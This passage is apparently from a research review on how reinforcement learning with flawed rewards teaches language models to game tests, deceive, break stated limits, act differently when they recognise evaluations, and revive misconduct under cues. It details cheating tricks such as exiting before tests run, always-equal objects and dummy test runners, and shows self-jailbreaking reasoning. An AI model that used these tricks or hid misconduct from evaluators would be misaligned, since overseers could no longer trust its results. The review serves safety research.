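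The problem remains if an automatic grader with loopholes replaces the user. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports experiments with four "vulnerability games", training tasks that each contain a loophole the researchers did not tell the model to use. IBM Research's article about the project, *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, describes the games.

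In one game, models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles and learned to behave safely only when the style resembled a test. In another, models earned reward for summaries that used the same words as a reference summary, and learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful. In a third, models had to write code inside a structured file that also contained a score, and they learned to change the score.

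The remaining game is closest to an agent reporting on its own work. The model answered a question and then stated whether its answer was correct, and the researchers audited only some of these statements. When audits were rare, models learned to claim success whether or not they had succeeded. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a claim of success earns 1 point, a false claim caught by an audit costs 4 points, and admitting a mistake earns nothing. If the audit rate is q, a false claim is worth (1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q points on average. This is positive whenever q is below 20%, so at any lower rate the reward favours lying every time. A developer could remove the incentive by auditing more often or by raising the penalty. (The point values are made up for illustration.)

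According to IBM Research, the models found the self-grading and writing-style loopholes by chance, and training then made them exploit those loopholes more often. In some cases performance on the intended task stayed the same or improved while exploitation increased, so a developer who monitored only task performance would not have noticed the problem.

IBM Research describes the exploits as broadly generalisable skills, but the paper's abstract describes transfer between tasks as "structured but limited". The abstract is the better guide because it is the researchers' own summary of their results. The abstract also reports that student models learned exploits through supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's outputs, and that in several cases exploits learned through reinforcement learning were more persistent. How hard an exploit is to train away may therefore depend on how the model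 learned it.

### Eleven models, three environments

These experiments leave open whether some models resist a flawed reward better than others. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted three of the tasks from Williams and colleagues: therapy-style conversations, advice about a new harmful activity, and political questions. Half the users were gameable. They trained the models using GRPO, with five replies to each prompt, and used a Llama model's prediction of each user's satisfaction as the reward.

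A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how harmful the replies were. The researchers calculated how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, and recorded the largest gap during training. The table shows rank correlations between this largest gap and properties of the models, which can range from −1 to +1. A positive number in the first row means that larger models tended to exploit gameable users more.

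| Property of the model before training | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Good score on a sycophancy test | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy task but more exploitative in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually changed the advice task to resemble the therapy task. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and exploitation. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users had a small and unreliable effect. When the researchers also removed differences in writing style between gameable and other users, the correlations approached those in the therapy task. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are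 also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

The paper attributes the protection in the therapy task to safety training. Its evidence is that two 7-billion-parameter base models became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. But chat models have also learned to follow instructions, which could account for some of the difference. The effect of size and capability changed direction between environments. The effect of safety training may or may not do the same, because the researchers compared base and chat models only in the therapy task.

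They propose that safety training protects a model by limiting what it tries. GRPO can reinforce only what appears among the sampled replies to a prompt. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, a group of five replies will include one about 0.5% of the time, so training will rarely have anything harmful to reinforce. Williams and colleagues used KTO and kept the ten best of 160 conversations with different prompts, so one highly rated harmful reply could make up a tenth of the good examples.

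Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed no gap between users before training, but the 4-billion-parameter model then developed a larger gap than the two smaller Qwen models. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed much safer. Ordinary testing before training would not have identified the vulnerable model.

Most safety benchmarks were no better at predicting the outcome. The sycophancy test predicted it well in the advice task, where the reward favoured similar behaviour, but not in the therapy task. A discrimination test correlated with exploitation in two tasks, but in opposite directions. These models' resistance to jailbreaks had almost no relation to how they responded to flawed rewards in any of the three tasks, but with only 11 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

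The models were small and fairly old by 2026 standards. The simulated ratings add further uncertainty, and the researchers found low agreement between their reward judge and a second language model. The rewards may also have favoured harm much less in therapy than in political questions. Among replies to gameable users, the harm score explained only 5% of the variation in reward for therapy, compared with 65% for political questions. This weak incentive could partly explain why larger models appeared safe in therapy, although Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the low figure might simply reflect how few harmful replies the models produced.

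### From betrayal in a game to selfish choices

There is less experimental evidence on aggression. The closest result is in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, for which Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent.

In each round of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Whether defecting raises a player's total score depends heavily on the opponent. Against someone who always cooperates, it earns 2 more points per round than cooperating. Against someone who retaliates, a single defection gains 2 points but can lose the player more than that in later rounds.

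The model learned to defect. Jiao and colleagues then tested it on three tasks it had not been trained on: the Dictator Game, in which a player divides money with someone who has no say; a standard measure of how people weigh their own gains against other people's; and a questionnaire on narcissism and rivalry. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than it had been before training.

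This suggests that a reward for exploiting one partner can change how a model treats others in unrelated situations. It is weaker evidence about aggression as defined earlier, because keeping more of the money is neither a threat nor coercion. A comparison with the untrained model also cannot separate the effect of rewarding defection from other effects of reinforcement learning. Training the same model for as long against an opponent who retaliates would help separate them.

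### Does reward hacking spread?

Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking in code leads to worse conduct elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reported that it did. The models learned to cheat on coding tasks, then behaved badly in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad conduct produces broad bad conduct. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because the models and training tasks were Anthropic's own.

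Two groups looked for the same effect in open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom described a reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026 (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tasks and gave the models no information about how to cheat (*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, July 2026).

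| | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B |
| Tasks | Contest programming with three shortcuts | Varied software tasks with many shortcuts |
| Information about the shortcuts | From the prompt, synthetic documents or both | None |
| KL penalty | None in some runs, small in others | None |
| Reward hacking | In most runs | In both models |
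| Wider misalignment | Inconsistent, up to 14.8% on average | Close to zero |

Golechha and colleagues chose programming problems that were hard to solve honestly. A model could instead pass by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, by creating an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, or by altering the test report. In some runs, the researchers described these shortcuts in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them at most settings of the KL penalty, so the reward for passing the tests was strong enough to override an explicit rule.

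In other runs, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the shortcuts. The prompts then did not mention the shortcuts. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in these runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers measured wider misalignment with six tests from the Anthropic study. They used a stricter judge because the original grading had counted gibberish and confusion in smaller models as misconduct. One Olmo 7B run with synthetic documents had an average misalignment rate of 12.8%, mostly because the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test. The average across the other five tests was 2.4%. The highest average, 14.8%, came from a run that accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, again mostly because the model framed the colleague, this time in 71% of cases.

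A 65% rate of framing a colleague would be alarming in any deployed agent, even when the average rate across tests is low. But these results look more like a few specific bad tendencies than a general change of character. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models the same way but with the shortcuts disabled. The Olmo 32B models trained on documents were clearly more misaligned than their control. The evidence for the 7B model was weaker because its control had also become somewhat more misaligned.

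Yudelson and Ivanov's models used a wider range of shortcuts. They overwrote test files, copied expected answers and skipped tests. GPT-OSS also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Before cheating, it often wrote something like "let's cheat" in its reasoning, whereas Kimi never openly stated that it was going to.

The trained models also cheated more often on several tests they had not been trained on, including one in which they played a chess program. But in unfamiliar environments they often gave up after trying one idea, and missed shortcuts that seemed obvious to the researchers. Their misalignment scores were close to zero on the six Anthropic tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed a test about disrupting a monitor, as it had before training.

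Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to produce misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt that condemned reward hacking in extreme terms, on the theory that a model rewarded for disobeying it might learn to see itself as bad. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, but the models showed almost no change on the misalignment tests. In the transcripts the researchers read, the models never mentioned the prompt.

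### Why the two studies differ

One possible explanation is that the synthetic documents teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character, so that learning to cheat also leads to other bad conduct. This would fit the results, since Anthropic found strong effects with documents and Yudelson and Ivanov found almost none without them. Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned. But documents cannot be necessary, because both Anthropic and Golechha's team found some misalignment in runs that described the shortcuts only in the prompt. A description in the prompt could have a similar effect to the documents, and Yudelson and Ivanov used neither.

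Another possibility is that the variety of tasks kept the cheating from spreading. A model that repeats a few tricks might learn that it is a cheater, whereas one that needs many different tricks might learn only when each is useful. Yudelson and Ivanov favour the idea that their models learned when to use each trick, but they are less convinced that variety was the cause. Anthropic's production tasks were probably at least as varied, and its models still became misaligned. Nearly all of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks also involved software, which may have kept the cheating within that field, although some of it carried over to tasks outside coding.

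The KL penalty is a weaker explanation. In an Olmo 32B comparison, Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment with a penalty of 0.02 than with none. With the penalty, the model more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. They suggest that a model that does not reason about cheating may have memorised how to cheat, and so learn less from it about how to behave elsewhere. But the finding comes from few runs, and in the prompted setting Olmo 7B had almost the same misalignment score with no penalty (4.0%) as with a penalty of 0.02 (4.3%). The effect is also in the wrong direction, since Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty and on this account their models should have become more misaligned.

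The choice of model explains more of the difference. GPT-OSS 120B, the only model in both studies, had similar results in each. Golechha and colleagues found only a minimal increase in misalignment when they described the shortcuts in its prompt, and a decrease when they combined the prompt with documents. They had trouble getting the model to cheat consistently, so too little cheating might have explained their result. But Yudelson and Ivanov got it to cheat reliably and still found almost no wider misalignment. The most misaligned models in the earlier study were Olmo models, which started reinforcement learning from less finished versions, whereas OpenAI had already completed its own training of GPT-OSS.

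Yudelson and Ivanov report, however, that GPT-OSS and Kimi both become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Supervised fine-tuning can push a model toward text it would rarely write itself, while reinforcement learning works from the model's own outputs. The earlier training of these models may therefore protect them against becoming misaligned through reinforcement learning but not through supervised fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by training Olmo on the more varied tasks and GPT-OSS on the contest problems, with and without documents, until all the models cheated equally often.

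The tests could also partly explain the low scores. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned Olmo 32B model it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well. The effects were small, though, and they tested only two models. Misconduct might also appear mainly when a prompt resembles the training tasks, a pattern known as conditional misalignment, in which case Yudelson and Ivanov's general tests could have missed it.

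### How often this happens in production training

These experiments show that a flawed reward can cause deception and rule-breaking in a model that rarely or never behaved that way before. How often this happens when companies train their products is still unknown from this work, because it depends on how many real training tasks have exploitable flaws, how easily a model finds them, and how often the developer notices. Most of the researchers chose or built tasks with flaws, so their results do not measure how common such tasks are.

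Models seem to differ greatly in how easily they find shortcuts. Kimi and GPT-OSS found their first ones fairly easily. Yudelson and Ivanov say that Anthropic reportedly struggled greatly to get Claude to find any without documents or prompts. If so, a flaw in a training task might have no effect on one model and a large effect on another.

Products provide some circumstantial evidence. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is what we would expect from their experiments, but these platforms may also attract more vulnerable users or have weaker safety training to begin with.

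Published experiments may also overstate how readily reward hacking leads to broader misalignment. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed and gone unpublished. Developers are best placed to settle this. They could count how often their models exploit flaws during production training, then repeat part of the training with those flaws fixed and compare the two models' behavior.

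## Training experiments that try to remove unwanted conduct

A developer who finds that a reward has taught a model to cheat can penalise the cheating, add examples of good conduct, or train the model to reason about the rules before it acts. Any of these may reduce misconduct in the developer's own tests. The developer has to do more work to find out whether the reduction holds in other situations and what brings the misconduct back.

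### When breaking a rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent can succeed within the rules but earns more reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs, either locally or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service keeps answering after the agent passes the limit, and the extra requests let it finish more jobs. The agent really does this extra work, and the reward measures it correctly but does not depend on the limit. In another task, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report, and it can raise its score by publishing an old report that no longer applies.

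Shen kept a task only if a program could show, by running the agent's own tools, that the agent could reach the basic goal without breaking a rule, and that it could earn more by breaking a rule than by any rule-abiding sequence of actions. Such a violation counts as profitable. A program also decides whether the agent broke a rule, so the results do not depend on an AI judge's opinion.

When Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on the task reward alone, violations increased sharply. Across nine versions of the request task, the original model never broke the limit in 36 attempts, while the trained model broke it in 32 of 36. On the software task, profitable violations rose from 1 attempt in 48 to all 48, and the model did much less of the repair work. On the request task, by contrast, the model became more productive even when it was allowed unlimited requests.

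Shen then mixed these conflict tasks with ordinary ones, in which the agent had permission to use more resources. After the same amount of training, a model trained on 25% conflict tasks committed profitable violations in 18.8% of test attempts on the request task, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on conflicts. But when training on the 25% mixture continued to 128 updates, the rate rose to 97.9% (47 of 48 attempts). On a similar task about spending a budget over several periods, it reached 83.3%.

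One likely reason is that the ordinary tasks did not discourage violations. Heavy use of the service was allowed in those tasks and, as in the other tasks, earned more reward. A model that learned to use the service as much as possible would therefore score well across the whole mixture of tasks.

### How large the penalty must be

Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule at any point, even if the agent later put things right. Let V_c be the highest reward available within the rules and V_s the highest available by breaking them. Every violating attempt loses the same amount, so the most profitable violation is now worth V_s − λ. Staying within the rules is the better strategy when

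V_c > V_s − λ, or equivalently λ > V_s − V_c

The penalty must therefore exceed the reward gap between the best violation and the best compliant strategy. Suppose the best violation earns 0.9 and the best compliant strategy earns 0.6. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the violation's reward to 0.7, which is still more than compliance earns, while a penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 0.5. Shen used a penalty of 1. Exceeding the gap only ensures that compliance earns more. If training also includes a KL penalty with coefficient β, the size of the effect depends on how far the violation penalty λ exceeds the gap, relative to β.

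Shen's programs detect every violation, which a developer of real products cannot count on. The condition is easy to extend to imperfect checks, though the arithmetic that follows is an addition and does not come from the paper. If the checks catch a fraction q of violations, a violation costs qλ on average, so the condition becomes

λ > (V_s − V_c) / q

If breaking a rule earns 0.3 more reward than following it, and checks catch one violation in five, the penalty must exceed 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for compliance to earn more on average. A penalty of 1 would lower the average reward for a violation by only 0.2, so breaking the rule would still earn more. If the checks also wrongly flag 5% of compliant attempts, the penalty must exceed 0.3/(0.2 − 0.05) = 2.

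This extension assumes that all violations are equally easy to catch. If they are not, each kind has its own threshold, and a heavy penalty may push the model toward kinds that the checks tend to miss. No penalty can deter a profitable violation that the checks never catch. Similarly, in the booking experiments by Williams and colleagues, a filter removed outright lies, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

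### What the penalty changed

The table shows Shen's results on the request task when training started from the original model. "Safe completion" means the agent met the basic goal without breaking a rule. A work score of 1 means the agent did all the available work.

| | Original model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
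| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalised model did more work when it was allowed to, so the penalty had not simply made it less active. Under the limit it did about as much work as the original model, and with wider permission it did nearly as much as the model trained on task reward alone. In one pair of runs on the same jobs, it sent 9 requests under the lower allowance and 17 under the higher one, and followed the rules both times.

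Shen also tested whether the reduction held in tasks with different rules. The models had trained only on tasks about resource limits. In the "changing evidence" tasks, the agent has to publish a correct product together with a valid test report and an approval. Partway through, the owner changes what the report must cover, and a later review changes the terms of the approval. An agent that goes ahead with its old documents breaks a rule even if the product is correct. The next table gives the models' rates of safe completion on these tasks.

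| Task outside training | Original model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence, 32 new tasks | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Changing evidence, set in a warehouse | 77.1% | 52.1% | 87.5% |
| Changing evidence, set in public services | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| Changing evidence and changing permissions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

On the 32 new tasks, the penalty raised safe completion from 53.1% to 89.1%. Part of this difference arose because training on task reward alone had made the model worse. Compared with the original model, the gain is about 22 percentage points. In the last row, where the owner could also withdraw and restore permission to use an outside vendor, the penalised model still failed to complete the task safely in 44% of attempts. The public-services version has the same rules as the warehouse version, yet its safe completion rate was barely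 half as high, so the training had not produced a general habit of checking whether a rule still applied.

Transfer was even weaker when Shen trained a model only on the software task and tested it on new versions of the budget task. The model made profitable violations in 27.4% of attempts after training with the penalty and 45.2% after training without it, compared with 32.3% for the original model. The penalised model had only 3 fewer profitable violations than the original in 62 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

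Training a model to stop violations it had already learned was also difficult. Shen took a model trained on task reward and trained it further, with or without the penalty. The version trained with the penalty still broke the request limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for the version trained without it.

One possible explanation is that GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If every attempt in a group breaks the rule, all receive the same penalty, which cancels out in the comparison. The model then learns only which violation earned the most reward. If a model breaks the rule in 92% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, about half of all groups of eight will contain only violations. A developer could try adding demonstrations of compliant work, which Shen left out to see what the model would learn from its own attempts.

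These experiments cover one small model, rules that the instructions state explicitly, and violations that a program can always detect. Shen measured how far violations fell and how well the reduction transferred, but did not search for prompts that bring the violations back or train the model further with the penalty switched off. Most of the violations are breaches of stated limits that involve no false statement, although an agent that passes off an old report as current is deceiving someone.

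### Training models to reason about honesty

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to reduce deception more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it acts. The policy prohibited acting covertly or misleading anyone, and required the model to raise the problem openly if it could not comply. The researchers first trained models on examples of reasoning that applied the policy, then used reinforcement learning with a judge model scoring outputs against it.

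After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and contained more than 180 environments. This is better evidence of a general reduction than a low rate on familiar tasks would be. The odds that o3 would act covertly fell by a factor of about 37. If the same factor applied everywhere, though, o3 would still act covertly 73% of the time in a context where it had previously done so 99% of the time.

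Some of the remaining failures were serious, though rare. The researchers also gave the anti-scheming training to a model that had already learned a hidden goal. The model mostly stopped pursuing the goal, but further attempts to provoke it still produced misbehaviour. By the definitions used earlier, the training suppressed this tendency without removing it.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test of alignment. To find out whether this evaluation awareness affected conduct, the researchers altered the reasoning on this point. The models took fewer covert actions when the altered reasoning described the situation as a test, and more when it did not. The researchers concluded that evaluation awareness might explain part of the fall in covert actions after training, but they could not say how much.

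By a rough calculation, awareness could explain the whole drop in o3's rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% only if o3 recognised at least 97% of the tests. This assumes that it never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training left its rate at 13% or higher when it does not. Recognising 97% seems high, but o3's visible reasoning cannot rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down. It is easier to believe that awareness explains part of the drop. If o3 recognised 90% of the tests and never acted covertly in them, its rate in the others would be 4%, which is well below 13% but ten times the reported figure.

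### Misconduct that returns with a cue

Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for covert actions in situations unlike the training tasks. By contrast, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on bad examples, applied common remedies, and then tested whether misconduct returned in situations that resembled those examples. All of their own experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

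The main dataset contains answers to programming requests in which the assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. Earlier work had shown that models trained on this dataset may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones, so the researchers mixed the insecure code with helpful, harmless answers to ordinary chat requests.

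Diluting the insecure code with other training data worked by the standard test, which asks eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%, so cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference for GPT-4o when the questions included the formatting instruction.

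Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples shifts a model's behaviour in general and also ties bad behaviour to features of the examples, such as code templates. Good chat examples counteract the general shift, but they provide little training on how to respond to prompts that look like code. The model can therefore fit both the good and the bad examples by behaving well in chat and badly when a prompt looks like code.

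The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% used fish and a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. People often ask about fishing and request Python strings, so this is a hidden tendency as defined earlier. A developer who did not know about the fish recipes would have little reason to test for it.

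Adding the good examples afterwards reduced misaligned answers more than mixing them in. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good chat examples. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding-style instruction, where the tendency was strongest. With the same instruction, the rate was 25.0% after training on the mixture with 90% insecure code. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers even with the instruction, so a trace of the tendency remained, mostly in answers to two of the eight questions.

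Another remedy, inoculation prompting, trains the model on bad examples with an added instruction that makes the bad conduct expected. The idea is that a model which behaves badly on request has less reason to become bad in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona when a question contains a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the formatting instruction was present. They then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In seven of them, the persona appeared at most 1% of the time when the prompt lacked this roleplaying instruction, and close to 100% of the time when the prompt included it. Some models also adopted the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests that similarity in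 wording to the training instruction can matter more than meaning.

### Why a model's own answers make safer training data

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, which researchers call on-policy data. To test whether on-policy data does less harm than text from another model, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. They compared training on answers GPT-4.1 had written itself with training on answers from Qwen3-32B, an open model.

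When the researchers later used the inoculation prompt with the standard questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With similar or opposite instructions, the version trained on its own text gave no misaligned answers. A model already tends to write its own answers when it sees the prompt, so training on them changes the model less. The researchers had to discard every answer containing a word that began with "a", because otherwise the model would have learned almost nothing. In tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, misalignment under a cue also increased as the model assigned lower probability to the training answers.

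DeepSeek-V3.1 became much less misaligned when it trained on its own answers rather than another model's, but Qwen3-32B did not. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt also fell, from 18.4% in the original version of the experiment to 3.1%, when the training text included the reasoning that led to each wrong answer. Part of that fall may have come from the format, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers kept the markers around the reasoning but deleted the reasoning.

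These results give some reason to expect less conditional misalignment from reinforcement learning, but they do not show that it disappears. Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training provides more direct evidence. After the models had learned to cheat, the researchers gave them ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents. Inoculation prompting did better in the same study, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90%. However, the tests did not include the inoculation prompt, which was the strongest cue for misalignment in the supervised fine-tuning experiments.

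This is probably the result on conditional misalignment that matters most for agents. Chat examples are plentiful and easy to score, so a developer may well use them for much of the safety training. A model could then pass a chat test and still sabotage work when it has tools.

### Does safety training survive later training?

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves well, perhaps to make it more helpful or better at mathematics. This could undo the earlier training even if none of the new examples are harmful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether this happens in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

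The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated jobs in which a legitimate request carries some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose of 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, the model asked for the correct dose. Safety in these tasks mostly means checking before acting, so the results may not apply to deception or coercion.

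Plaut used DPO first to make the agents safer and then to make them more helpful. AI judges scored each quality from 0 to 3. The table shows their average scores across the four models for the runs with weaker regularisation (β = 0.05), calculated from the per-model figures in the paper.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
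| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |

To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut divides the safety advantage that remains after both rounds by the advantage before the second round, using the model trained only on helpfulness as the baseline:

(2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 0.84

On average, about 84% of the gain remained. The average was also 84% with stronger regularisation, and results ranged from 64% to slightly over 100% across models and settings. When Plaut reversed the order of training, almost none of the helpfulness advantage remained after the later safety training.

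The effects of safety training may have lasted simply because the helpfulness training that followed was too weak to be a severe test. Helpfulness training on its own did not raise the average helpfulness score. After safety training, it closed only about a fifth of the helpfulness gap between the safety-trained models and those trained for helpfulness alone. Plaut considers it unlikely that the helpfulness training was ineffective, but has not ruled it out.

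Across all the training combinations in the experiment, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and the relationship accounted for 77% of the variation. Even training on both qualities at once did not produce agents that scored well on both, although the training data included attempts that did, such as gathering more information and then acting. This may be partly because there were fewer usable training pairs for the combined goal. Shen's penalty did not reduce helpfulness on the request task. The difference might come from the method, since GRPO lets a model find which of its own strategies are both safe and productive, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

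Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that refusals of harmful requests were much less durable. They tested open models on 313 harmful requests before and after reasoning training on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before the training and between 60% and 95% of the time after it. Some models received this training through supervised fine-tuning and others only through reinforcement learning, so on-policy data did not prevent the problem.

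In many cases, the model's written reasoning included an excuse that the user had not given. When one model was asked for a way to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, it speculated that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it occurred in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The models could still recognise harmful requests, correctly answering "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether each request was safe.

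The excuses seem to affect whether the model complies. Yong and Bach measured two patterns of internal activity in one model, s1.1-7B: one corresponds to complying with a request and the other to regarding it as harmful. After a self-justifying sentence, the compliance pattern increased and the perceived-harm pattern decreased. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, neither pattern changed much. Strengthening the perceived-harm pattern after a self-justifying sentence also made the model refuse more often.

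Several differences could explain why this result is so unlike Plaut's. Reasoning training teaches a model to produce long passages of thought, which its earlier safety training may never have covered. In Plaut's experiment, both rounds used the same kind of task and format. Helpfulness scores were also almost uncorrelated with safety in Plaut's training data, so training for helpfulness put little pressure on the model to stop checking before it acted. A harder test would reward agents for speed, or for finishing without asking the user questions, and would continue until helpfulness had clearly recovered. Plaut also notes earlier studies in which training search agents to be more useful weakened their refusals, so agents do not seem to be protected from this effect in general.

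In at least one model, a small number of safety examples prevented the loss of refusals. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original Qwen model and added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 reasoning problems. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. But the reasoning behind about 37% of its safe answers still contained a self-justifying passage, in which the model gave an innocent explanation for the request before refusing anyway. The added examples had mostly changed what the model did after generating such an excuse, and it still generated them.

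## Tests and incident reports on finished models

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, or models that researchers had deliberately trained on flawed rewards or bad examples. The models that companies release have gone through much more training, some of it aimed at reducing deception and rule-breaking. Outsiders can rarely inspect that training, but they can test the finished model and read what developers disclose when something goes wrong.

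### Stated tendencies and sycophancy

Early tests asked models questions about themselves. Perez and colleagues (2022) compared the tendencies that language models stated after different amounts of RLHF and found that some undesired ones increased with more RLHF. This suggested that RLHF can make a model worse in some respects while improving it in others. But these tests measured only what models said about themselves, and a model may say that it would always admit a failed step yet still conceal one when it works as an agent.

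Later research further supports this finding for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some kinds of sycophancy can strengthen after RLHF, possibly because people's preferences favour agreeable answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic that supports this explanation. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

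The same paper cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, while larger scale and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. Developers often use RLVR for reasoning training, so different kinds of reinforcement learning may have opposite effects on sycophancy. Sycophancy also appeared in the FlipFlop experiment, where challenging models' answers with "Are you sure?" lowered the performance of all ten models tested.

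### War games with and without safety tuning

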